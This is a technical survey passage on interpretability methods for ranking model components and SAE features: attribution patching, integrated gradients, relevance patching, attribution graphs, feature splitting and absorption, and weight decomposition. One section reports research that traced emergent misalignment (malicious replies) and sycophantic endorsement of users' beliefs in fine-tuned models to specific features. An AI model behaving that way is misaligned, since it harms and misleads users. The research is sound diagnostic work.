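$$\hat s_u(x) = (\tilde a - a_u)^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_u}\right|_{x} .$$

In practice, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store every unit's activation.
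2. Run it on the original prompt, store the activations again and compute the metric.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric, which leaves a gradient at every activation.
4. For each unit, take the dot product of its gradient with the difference between its two activations.

Scoring more units adds little computation, because the gradients are intermediate results of an ordinary backward pass, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Scoring units on 100 prompt pairs takes 200 forward and 100 backward passes, whether the units are the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small or the 32,768 features of an SAE on Pythia-70M. Exact patching takes 14,400 runs for the heads and about 3.3 million for the SAE features. Zero and mean ablation don't need the contrasting run, because $\tilde a$ is zero or a stored average.

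The estimate is exact if the metric is a linear function of the activation between $a_u$ and $\tilde a$. Otherwise the leading error is the term with $H$, which grows with the square of the distance between the two activations, so the score is more likely to be inaccurate for a unit whose activation changes a lot between the prompts. The estimate also shares the limitations of the intervention it approximates, so it too gives a dormant backup unit a score of zero.

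### Scoring the connections between components

The same expansion works for edges, the connections that carry the output of one component to the input of a later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 of them between the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. The input of a component $v$ is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. If one corrupts only the contribution that $u$ makes to $v$, the input of $v$ changes by $z'_u - z_u$, the difference between the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts. The first-order effect is therefore

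$$\hat s_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_{\mathrm{in}(v)}\, m ,$$

with the gradient taken at the input of $v$. One gradient per component serves all the edges that enter it, and one difference serves all the edges that leave, so edge attribution patching still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

Syed and colleagues took the absolute values of these scores, averaged them over prompt pairs and kept the top $k$ edges as the circuit. They compared this method, edge attribution patching, with ACDC, which goes through the graph and tests edges by exact patching. They measured how well each method recovered circuits that people had worked out by hand for three tasks: IOI, completing Python documentation strings, and naming a year later than a given one. Edge attribution patching did best on two of the tasks, and a version of ACDC did best on the third. This is surprising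 because edge attribution patching approximates the quantity that ACDC measures. The comparison treats the hand-made circuits as correct, though, and Syed and colleagues themselves call such circuits imperfect.

### Two units on the path from one prompt to the other

To see how a gradient can put units in the wrong order, imagine moving one unit's activation gradually from its original value to its patched value. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1 and define

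$$g_u(t) = m\bigl(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_u = a_u + t\,(\tilde a - a_u))\bigr) - m(x).$$

Exact patching gives $g_u(1)$, the value of the curve at its endpoint. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the activation difference, which by the chain rule equals $g_u'(0)$, the slope of the curve at its start.

Suppose unit A changes the metric by $t^2$ and unit B changes it by $0.5t$. Patching moves $t$ from 0 to 1, so it gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.5. Attribution patching uses the slopes at $t = 0$, which are $2t = 0$ for A and 0.5 for B. This reverses the ranking and makes A, the more important unit, appear to have no effect on the output.

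| Unit | Effect at point $t$ | Exact patching | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $t^2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | $0.5t$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A curve like A's appears whenever a unit feeds both factors of a product and both factors are zero on the original prompt. With some metrics, every unit's curve starts flat. One example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It is zero when nothing has changed and never negative, so the unaltered model is at its minimum, where all gradients are zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by using task-specific metrics, such as a difference between two logits.

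### Integrated gradients along one activation

The last column of the table comes from integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues developed for attributing a network's prediction to the parts of its input, such as pixels or words, and that others have since applied to internal units. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the height of the curve is the integral of its slope:

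$$g_u(1) = \int_0^1 g_u'(t)\,dt = (\tilde a - a_u)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla F_u\bigl(a_u + t(\tilde a - a_u)\bigr)\,dt .$$

For A the integral of $2t$ is 1, and for B the integral of 0.5 is 0.5. If one unit moves alone and the metric is reasonably smooth, the method is exact in the limit of many steps. In practice one averages the gradient over $N$ points:

$$\hat s_u = (\tilde a - a_u)^\top\, \frac1N \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla F_u\bigl(a_u + t_k(\tilde a - a_u)\bigr) .$$

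Marks and colleagues used ten points, $t = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$. This gives A a score of 1.1, because the points include the steep end of the curve at $t = 1$ and leave out the flat end at $t = 0$. Shifting each point back by 0.1 would give 0.9, and using the midpoint of each interval would give exactly 1. The error shrinks with more steps, but with ten it is large enough to change the order of units whose scores are close.

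The number of backward passes depends on how the units are connected. Units that don't influence one another, such as features in the same SAE, can share a run. Units that feed into one another need separate runs, because moving the earlier unit along its path changes the activation of the later one, which has to start from its original value. The number of passes therefore grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model. Pythia-70M has six layers, and Marks and colleagues scored both the blocks' outputs and the residual stream after each layer, so ten steps require more than a hundred backward passes per prompt pair. They describe the method as practical because their models are small.

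### Blending the inputs instead

Hanna and colleagues removed the dependence on depth by moving the interpolation to the start of the model. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the two prompts at the level of token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and runs the model on each blend. If $e$ holds the embeddings of the original prompt and $e'$ those of the corrupted one, the score of an edge is

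$$\hat s_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac1N \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_{\mathrm{in}(v)}\, m\Bigl(e' + \tfrac{k}{N}(e - e')\Bigr) .$$

Each blended prompt gives gradients for every edge at once. Hanna and colleagues chose $N = 5$, so the method takes about five times as much compute as a single-gradient estimate, however deep the model is. It also works with KL divergence, because the blended prompts produce predictions that differ from the original ones and the gradient is no longer zero.

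This saving changes what the score means. The integral for a single unit changes only that unit, but a blended prompt changes everything together, so the gradient for one edge reflects a state in which all the others have also changed. If the metric is the product $f_1 f_2$ and both factors go from 0 to 1, patching either one alone leaves the product at 0, so both should score 0 by that standard. Along the joint path, the gradient with respect to $f_1$ is $f_2 = t$, which averages one half, so each factor scores 0.5. This is arguably the better answer, as it equals the Shapley value and splits the credit between two units that affect the metric only together, but it differs from the single-unit effect that attribution patching was meant to estimate.

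Hanna and colleagues say that a similar method, which interpolates activations as Marks and colleagues do, is slower than EAP-IG and performs about as well. They compared methods by the faithfulness of the resulting circuits, meaning how much of the model's performance remains after corrupting every edge outside the circuit. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits matched or beat those from a single gradient. They selected edges by a greedy search over absolute scores because it gave more faithful circuits than taking the $n$ highest-scoring edges. A high score therefore makes an edge more likely to be included but does not guarantee it.

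### Relevance patching

Another way to repair the estimate is to leave the number of passes alone and change how the backward pass works. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient $\rho_u$ taken from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining neural networks:

$$\hat s_u = (\tilde a - a_u)^\top \rho_u .$$

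Relevance propagation starts with the metric at the output and passes it backward, layer by layer, as a quantity called relevance. Each layer divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays roughly constant. An input's relevance is its activation times $\rho$, and ordinary gradients fail to preserve the total when they meet a nonlinear operation. RelP therefore applies a separate rule to each kind of operation. The forward pass is unchanged, and the rules mostly work by treating part of a computation as a constant when differentiating:

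| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
| --- | --- |
| Normalisation | Treat the scale that divides the vector as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights, which decide how much each token contributes, as constants |
| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | Write the function as the input times a factor, and treat the factor as a constant |
| Product of two signals, as in gated MLPs | Pass back half of the usual gradient |
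| Linear layer | Use the ordinary gradient, or a variant that suppresses noise or favours positive contributions |

GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2, equals $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rule for activation functions treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant factor and uses it in place of the slope. At $x = -1$, GELU's value is −0.159 and its slope is −0.083. If a patch moves the input to 0, the true change is +0.159. The slope predicts −0.083, which has the wrong sign, while the factor, $\Phi(-1) = 0.159$, predicts the change exactly. The factor is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point, so it is exact for moves to zero and often more accurate than the gradient over long distances. If the patch moves the input to +1 instead, the true change is 1. The factor predicts only 0.317, but this is still closer than the slope's prediction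 of −0.167.

RelP halves the gradient of a product for a similar reason. If both factors come from the same input, gradient times activation counts the product twice. Unit A is such a case. Its slope at the patched end, where $t = 1$, is 2, and halving it gives the correct score of 1. At the original end the slope is zero, so RelP would miss A there too. The score therefore depends on the direction of patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) evaluates the RelP coefficients on the corrupted prompt, whereas Jafari and colleagues evaluate them on the original one.

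RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. Its accuracy depends on whether the quantities it holds constant change little between the two prompts. This is a strong condition for attention, because RelP treats the attention weights as fixed. A unit that matters only because it makes a later head attend to a different token therefore gets no credit through that head. This may partly explain why RelP's gains over attribution patching were large on MLP outputs and the residual stream but smaller on attention outputs. The researcher also has to choose rules for each architecture, which the plain gradient doesn't require. The conservation guarantee doesn't fully carry over, because it applies to the activation times $\rho$, while RelP multiplies $\rho$ by a difference of activations.

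On three types of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Jafari and colleagues found that feature circuits from RelP were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients and took far less computation. This is encouraging, but it covers one very small model and single-token predictions. Two approximations can also produce equally usable circuits but rank the units differently, and Li and Subramani found only a weak correlation between EAP-IG and RelP scores.

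### Scoring sparse autoencoder features

For SAE features, attribution patching becomes especially simple. Feature $i$ adds $f_i(h)\,d_i$ to the activation vector $h$, so by the chain rule the gradient of the metric with respect to $f_i$ is the ordinary gradient at $h$ projected onto the feature's direction:

$$\hat s_i = \bigl(\tilde f_i - f_i\bigr)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_h m .$$

The gradient at $h$ is a single vector, and one matrix multiplication turns it into scores for every feature in the dictionary. Setting $\tilde f_i$ to zero gives an estimate for ablation instead of patching.

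Marks and colleagues treat the SAE as if it were part of the model. Wherever they have trained an SAE, they rewrite the activation as the sum of its features, the bias and the reconstruction error. This leaves the activation's value unchanged but makes the features part of the computation. The error is defined as the activation minus the reconstruction, so if a feature rose, the reconstruction would rise and the error would fall by the same amount. The sum would not change, and the gradient for every feature would be zero. To avoid this, they treat the error as a constant when computing the feature gradients.

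The error term has its own score, the dot product of the gradient at $h$ with the change in the error vector. This score covers a whole vector, so a highly ranked error node indicates a gap in the dictionary and does not correspond to a concept.

Nodes whose absolute score exceeds a threshold stay in the circuit. The next step is to score the edges between them. For an upstream node $u$ and a downstream node $d$ in adjacent parts of the model, the estimate is

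$$\hat s_{u \to d} = \nabla_d\, m \;\cdot\; \nabla_u d \;\cdot\; (\tilde u - u),$$

which multiplies how far patching $u$ would move $d$ by how much a move in $d$ affects the metric. Residual-stream features in neighbouring layers need a correction. Part of the influence of one on the other runs through the attention and MLP blocks in between, which have edges of their own, so Marks and colleagues subtract those paths to avoid counting them twice.

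The node and edge thresholds were set by hand for each task. They were 0.1 and 0.01 for agreement across a relative clause, and 0.4 and 0.04 for a circuit that continues number sequences. A threshold is in units of the metric, so the same number can be strict on one task and lax on another.

Marks and colleagues found that the single-gradient estimate was accurate for most features and error terms but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients for their main circuits. Because gradient estimates take little compute, they could also automate the search and find thousands of circuits, which would have been impractical with exact patching. They grouped passages into clusters by the model's internal state as it predicted the next token, then computed a circuit for each cluster. One cluster contained contexts where the next word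 is "to", and its circuit had two separate mechanisms, one for words that take an infinitive directly ("They were excited to") and one for objects that precede the infinitive ("They asked us to"). Marks and colleagues regard the evaluation of these clusters and circuits as an open problem, and examples chosen for interest are weak evidence of how good the typical circuit is.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied the approach with attribution patching to Google's Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They studied prompts that demonstrate a task through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and had to change the method in two ways. First, they sorted the tokens into types, such as inputs, arrows and outputs, and gave each pair of a feature and a token type one score,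 the sum of the feature's effects on all tokens of that type. Second, they changed the metric. When they measured the loss on the last example only, features relevant to the task often received strongly negative scores on the earlier examples. They suspected that gradients faded as they propagated backward, or that the model was largely copying from the repetitive prompt. Measuring the loss on every example except the first made the task features stand out. The resulting circuit contained one group of features that detect which task the examples illustrate and another that carry it out.

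### Finding the features behind an unwanted behaviour

OpenAI's interpretability team has used the single-gradient estimate to look for the causes of bad behaviour in a model's replies. Their earlier method compared a model before and after fine-tuning, then used steering to test the features whose activations had changed most. That method needs two closely related models, and a large change in a feature's activation doesn't imply a large effect on the behaviour.

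Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, work with one model and many replies. They define a feature's effect on a given reply as the change in the reply's loss when one replaces the activation along the feature's direction with its average over many prompts, which is mean ablation. For prompt token $t$, with activation $h_t$, average activation $\bar h$ and loss gradient $g_t$, the estimate is

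$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((h_t - \bar h)\cdot d_i\bigr).$$

A positive value means that the feature made the reply more likely. They average over the tokens of the prompt and then subtract the score that the same feature gets for a second reply to the same prompt, one without the unwanted behaviour. In a language model, activations at the prompt's tokens don't depend on what comes later, so the second bracket is the same for both replies. The difference therefore comes entirely from the gradients:

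$$\Delta_{i,t} = -\,\bigl((g_t - g'_t) \cdot d_i\bigr)\,\bigl((h_t - \bar h)\cdot d_i\bigr),$$

where $g'_t$ is the gradient for the second reply.

A feature ranks high only if both its activation and its gradient are large. Dupre la Tour and Mossing contrast this with ranking by the gradient alone, which finds features that could push the model towards a reply, whether or not they were active. Multiplying by the activation restricts the list to features that probably did push the model towards it. As a simplification, they use the projection of the model's activation onto the feature's direction instead of the SAE's own activation $f_i$. A feature that is inactive in the SAE can therefore still get a nonzero score if its direction overlaps with those of active features.

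Their first case was a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which had then become malicious in unrelated conversations (known as emergent misalignment). They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned replies, scored the features of a dictionary (they typically use one with about 2 million), and took the 100 features whose scores differed most between the two kinds of reply. To check them, they steered the misaligned model away from each feature and a separate, well-behaved model towards it, and had GPT-5 grade the replies. More of these features changed the behaviour than of the top 100 by activation difference, and the average change was larger. A second case, in which a model endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, used 148 pairs and gave the same result.

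The same feature ranked first on both lists. Its strongest activations came from heated political writing. Steering towards it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature on either list, which independently supports its top rank. The experiment gives less information about the ranking as a whole, because the team steered only with features from the two lists and compared the lists only as groups. It would not have found an important feature that both methods missed.

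### Influence in an attribution graph

Attribution graphs start with the edges between units and rank the nodes from them, whereas the scores described so far measure each unit's effect on the output and add edges afterwards. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds an attribution graph for a single prompt. The method replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose sparse features read the residual stream at one layer and predict the output of the MLP blocks in that layer and later ones. It holds the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original model's run on the prompt, much as RelP does in its backward pass, and adds error nodes for what the transcoder fails to predict.

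With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The weight of the edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is the source's activation times the rate at which it changes the target's input,

$$W_{st} = f_s\,\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_t}{\partial f_s},$$

with all other features held still. For the graph of the transcoder model this decomposition is exact, but it describes the original model only as far as the transcoder is a good substitute and the attention weights would indeed stay put.

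Even one short prompt can activate a great many features, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the weights and rescale them so that the edges entering each node sum to 1. Call the result $A$. The influence of one node on another is then the sum over all paths that connect them, where the value of a path is the product of its edges:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

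A node's overall influence is its influence on the candidate output tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Pruning keeps the smallest set of nodes that together account for a chosen share of the total influence, such as 80%. A similar rule determines which edges to keep.

Ranking features by influence can give a different order from ranking them by ablation. Suppose the output receives +3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q. P gets half of its input from a third feature, R, and half from a word in the prompt, while Q gets all of its input from R. Influence is calculated from absolute values, so P scores 0.75 and Q scores 0.25. R reaches the output through both, so its influence is $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.625$, which places it second. If R is removed and the features respond in proportion to their inputs, P loses half of its activation, which lowers the output by 1.5,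 and Q becomes inactive, which raises it by 1. The output changes by only 0.5, compared with 3 for removing P and 1 for removing Q, so R ranks last by ablation. Taking absolute values keeps R in the graph, which is sensible for explaining how the model reached its answer, but the resulting scores may not identify the feature whose removal would change the answer most.

### Scale, and gradients as a first screen

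The best argument for gradient scores is that exact measurement is impractical for many rankings. Measuring OpenAI's 2 million features exactly would take 2 million forward passes for each reply, or 140 million for the 70 replies in its first case study. Syed and colleagues left exact patching of every edge out of two of their three comparisons because it took too much compute, even though both used GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. At this scale, the practical alternatives are to score far fewer units or to rank by activation, which, judging by the OpenAI comparison, is worse at finding causes.

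Averaging also reduces error. The same SAE feature appears in many prompts and at many tokens, so errors that vary between prompts partly cancel out, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing note. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. If a unit's curve is flat at the start on every prompt, its average estimate is as wrong as the individual ones.

These scores are most defensible as a screen, where gradients produce a shortlist of units to test with exact interventions. The shortlist only has to include the important units, in any order, because the exact test will remove those that don't belong. For the 32,768 features of the Pythia-70M dictionary, patching only the top 1,000 on 100 prompts takes 100,000 runs instead of 3.3 million. Syed and colleagues recommend this two-stage approach for circuits. On the documentation-string task, they ran ACDC on the subgraph that edge attribution patching had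 kept, which recovered the known circuit better than edge attribution patching alone. OpenAI's procedure also has two stages, with steering as the second.

Underrating a unit in the screen is worse than overrating it, because an overrated unit only wastes some exact runs, while an underrated one may never be tested. A longer shortlist can catch units whose estimates are somewhat too low, but not unit A, whose estimate is exactly zero, like those of the thousands of features with no effect. Finding A requires a gradient from another point on the path, which is why the method uses five or ten steps instead of one.

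## The view that features must be agreed on before they can be ranked

Exact patching and gradient estimates both start from a list of units. For attention heads and MLP blocks, the architecture determines the list. For features, researchers have to define the list themselves, and they disagree about what belongs on it. On this view, a ranking of features depends on the definition used, because changing the definition changes which features are listed, how many there are and how much of the model's behaviour each accounts for. More careful measurement wouldn't help, since researchers have to choose a definition before they can measure any effects.

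*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers use "feature" for neurons, directions in activation space and circuit nodes, among other things. All of these are internal parts that researchers can intervene on. The paper treats the loose usage as real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

### Rival definitions

The most intuitive definition of a feature is a property of the input that people can name, such as being a verb or mentioning a bridge. Elhage and colleagues argue in their superposition paper that this is too narrow. If AlphaFold, a protein-folding model, relied on a chemical structure that no chemist had noticed, that structure ought to count as a feature. Under this definition, a unit that nobody can label would be left out of the ranking, however large its effect. But without the requirement that people can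 name the property, any function of the input could be a feature, and the list would be endless because it would include combinations such as "cat plus car" as well as "cat" and "car".

Elhage and colleagues had another definition in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They called this definition slightly circular and thought it important not to settle on one too early. It favours "cat" over "cat plus car", but nobody can inspect the imagined network to find out which features a real one should have.

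*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "feature" that are often confused. The vehicle is the internal part, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what that part represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers intervene on vehicles but usually report their rankings by content. If two vehicles carry the same content, neither vehicle's score measures the importance of that content.

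A common definition, given in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), treats features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. A feature defined this way can be subtracted from an activation, but the space has infinitely many directions, so someone still has to choose among them. The same direction can also have different effects in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual SAE features in many contexts and recorded how the output logits changed each time. Few features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B pushed the logits in one consistent direction. Features tied to stored facts, such as a city's country, more often had structured effects, though these usually spanned several directions. Features that help with copying or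 rule-following had mostly scattered effects, which makes sense if what the model copies changes from prompt to prompt. An importance score reduces a feature's effect on the output to one number, so it can be high even if the feature does something different each time.

Some concepts may need more than one direction. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that Engels and colleagues found a group of SAE features in GPT-2 whose reconstructions of weekday names form a cycle. Locating a point on a circle takes two coordinates. If a day sits at $(1, 0)$, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives both coordinates a size of 0.71 without moving the day. Each axis's score therefore depends on how the axes are drawn, and only the score for the whole plane stays the same.

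Researchers can avoid most of these questions by calling whatever an SAE learns a feature, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) does. Features can then be counted, and how they relate to human concepts is a separate question. But the list of features then depends on the SAE. Hoang and colleagues used a learned mask to find the smallest set of features needed to transfer the attribute "country" from one city to another. The set contained 12,900, 3,654 and 2,828 features for three SAEs that had the same layer and width (about 65,000 features) but different training methods.

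*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a feature as any geometric structure in activation space, whatever its shape, whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. It adds that one concept may have several such structures. Under this definition, a direction with no causal effect would not be a feature, so it would be left out of the ranking instead of placed last.

### Splitting, and a ranking that changes while the model stays the same

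Larger dictionaries tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues described the standard example, which Leask and colleagues retell. In a small SAE, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three base64 features instead, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

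Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found splitting in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. In one SAE with about 16,000 features, "starts with L" was split between two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. To detect splits, they trained one probe on the best $k$ features and another on the best $k+1$, and counted a split if the extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Splits were more common in SAEs that use fewer features per token.

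Splitting can reorder a ranking without any change in the model. Suppose feature F, which detects base64, has an effect of 0.9 on the metric, and a rival G has an effect of 0.5. F ranks first. In a larger dictionary, F splits into three features, each active on a third of the prompts:

| Dictionary | Feature | Effect on letter prompts | Effect on digit prompts | Effect on ASCII prompts | Average over all prompts | Average over prompts where active |
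| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | F | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Small | G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Large | F1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Large | F2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Large | F3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Large | G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the usual average over all prompts, the three pieces score 0.3 each and G now ranks first, although the model's computation hasn't changed. A circuit that keeps units scoring above 0.4 would contain F and G with the small dictionary but only G with the large one, so base64 would disappear from the explanation. Averaging only over prompts where a feature is active gives each piece 0.9 again, but then G drops to fourth. That average also doesn't help if the three pieces are active together and each supplies a third of F's old contribution, because each then scores 0.3 on every prompt. No single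 correction factor would restore the order, because some features split and others don't.

### Absorption

A split feature is still easy to recognise, because each piece responds to a sensible part of the original concept. Chanin and colleagues describe a less visible failure, which they call feature absorption. It arises when one concept implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it must start with S.

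Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for "short", both of unit length and at right angles. The activation on the word "short" is $s + w$. A dictionary that matches the concepts uses two features, each with activation 1. But the SAE can make its "short" feature point along $s + w$ and keep the "starts with S" feature off on that word. The reconstruction is the same, with one active feature instead of two. If the SAE is trained with a penalty on the sum of activations, the penalty also falls, from 2 to about 1.41, because a single unit-length direction needs an activation of only $\sqrt 2$.

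Chanin and colleagues first reproduced absorption with four artificial concepts in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let concept 1, which occurred 5% of the time, appear only alongside concept 0, which occurred 25% of the time. The feature for concept 0 stopped firing whenever concept 1 was present, and the direction of the feature for concept 1 became the sum of the two concepts' directions. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, so it can occur even when training works as intended.

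Researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples and then asked it for the first letters of words. They measured the correct letter's logit minus the average logit of the other letters. A probe provided the reference direction for "starts with S", and one feature of a layer-3 SAE matched it well, with an F1 score of 0.81. That feature did not activate on the word "short", although the model can spell it. A feature for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating it had by far the largest effect of any feature. The effect was no longer significant once they removed the probe's direction from the feature, which is good evidence that the absorbed "starts with S" component was responsible.

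They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. Their measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the main feature is completely off and a single other feature dominates. The test also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to a later token.

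Unlike splitting, absorption moves credit from the general feature to the specific one. Suppose each concept in the toy experiment adds 1 to the metric when present. Without absorption, concept 0 would score 0.25 on average and concept 1 would score 0.05. After absorption, the feature for concept 0 fires on only 20% of inputs and scores 0.20. Ablating the feature for concept 1 now removes both directions, so its score doubles to 0.10. An unrelated feature that is present on 5% of inputs and adds 1.5 scores 0.075, so it drops from second place to third. Anyone relying on the feature labels would also conclude that concept 1 matters twice as much as it does.

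### The argument that SAE features are not canonical units

These problems could come from using the wrong dictionary, if another one contains the model's true features. Leask and colleagues tested whether such a dictionary exists. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a complete set of features. The researchers trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and used two more for Gemma 2 2B. They then inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction error fell, the inserted feature had added new information, and if it rose, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counted it twice. They couldn't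 test every combination, so as a shortcut they treated a feature as new if its cosine similarity with every feature of the smaller SAE was below a threshold.

Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE's dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the next smaller one. One of these new features fires on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. A ranking based on the smaller dictionary can't list "make sure", because most of the information about the phrase is in the reconstruction error.

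Using the largest dictionary doesn't solve this, because larger dictionaries also combine features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and representing a blue square takes two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square takes only one feature, and the sparsity penalty rewards using fewer. For a task that depends only on colour, the ranking from the six-feature dictionary is headed by "blue", while the ranking from the nine-feature dictionary has three kinds of blue shape and no feature for blue alone.

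To see whether real features were combinations, they trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Its features resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features, and replacing them with the nearest features from that SAE did little harm.

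The evidence on atomicity is weaker than the evidence on completeness. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the directions, leaving a large part of a typical feature unexplained. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and had it choose the matching feature from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But they had written each part's description from examples of the features that contain it, including the one to be matched, which made the test easier. They acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. The order of a ranking therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of dictionary size.

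### Features as parts of the weights

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire have moved the search from activations to weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top .$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction of the matrix's input and writes one direction of its output. Decomposing a four-layer model with 67 million parameters produced 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token.

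They decide which ones it needs with a score called causal importance, but this is not an ablation effect. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the method, calls direct measurement intractable and trains small networks to predict the value. In the newer version, training works as follows:

1. A separate network reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent $c$ a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token.
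2. Each subcomponent gets a multiplier between $g_c$ and 1. Some multipliers are random, and others come from a search for the values that do the most damage.
3. The model runs with the multiplied weights, and the loss includes how far its predictions move, measured as KL divergence.
4. A penalty on $\sum_c g_c^{\,p}$, with $p > 0$, pushes every importance towards 0.

A subcomponent's importance score should therefore end up near 0 if shrinking or deleting it, alone or with any other unimportant subcomponents, doesn't change the output. This discourages splitting. Suppose training replaced one subcomponent with three specialists, each important only in its own context. In the first context, the multipliers of the other two could still be as high as 1, and adding their outputs to that of the first would make the total too large and point it in the wrong direction.

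Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of available subcomponents eightfold. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. In a second comparison, 57.0% of a transcoder's features had more than one close match in a dictionary eight times as large, compared with 2.7% for their own method. This is weaker evidence than the first result, because their subcomponents had few close matches of any kind across runs of different sizes, and a unit without any match can't have two.

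Causal importance has drawbacks as a score for ranking. In practice its values are mostly near 0 or 1, so averaging them over many tokens measures how often the model needs a subcomponent, not how much it contributes. The scores are also undetermined when subcomponents are redundant. If the output is $\max(a, b)$ and both subcomponents supply 1, the output stays correct as long as one of them has importance 1. The penalty then pushes the other's importance to 0, but steps 1 to 4 don't determine which.

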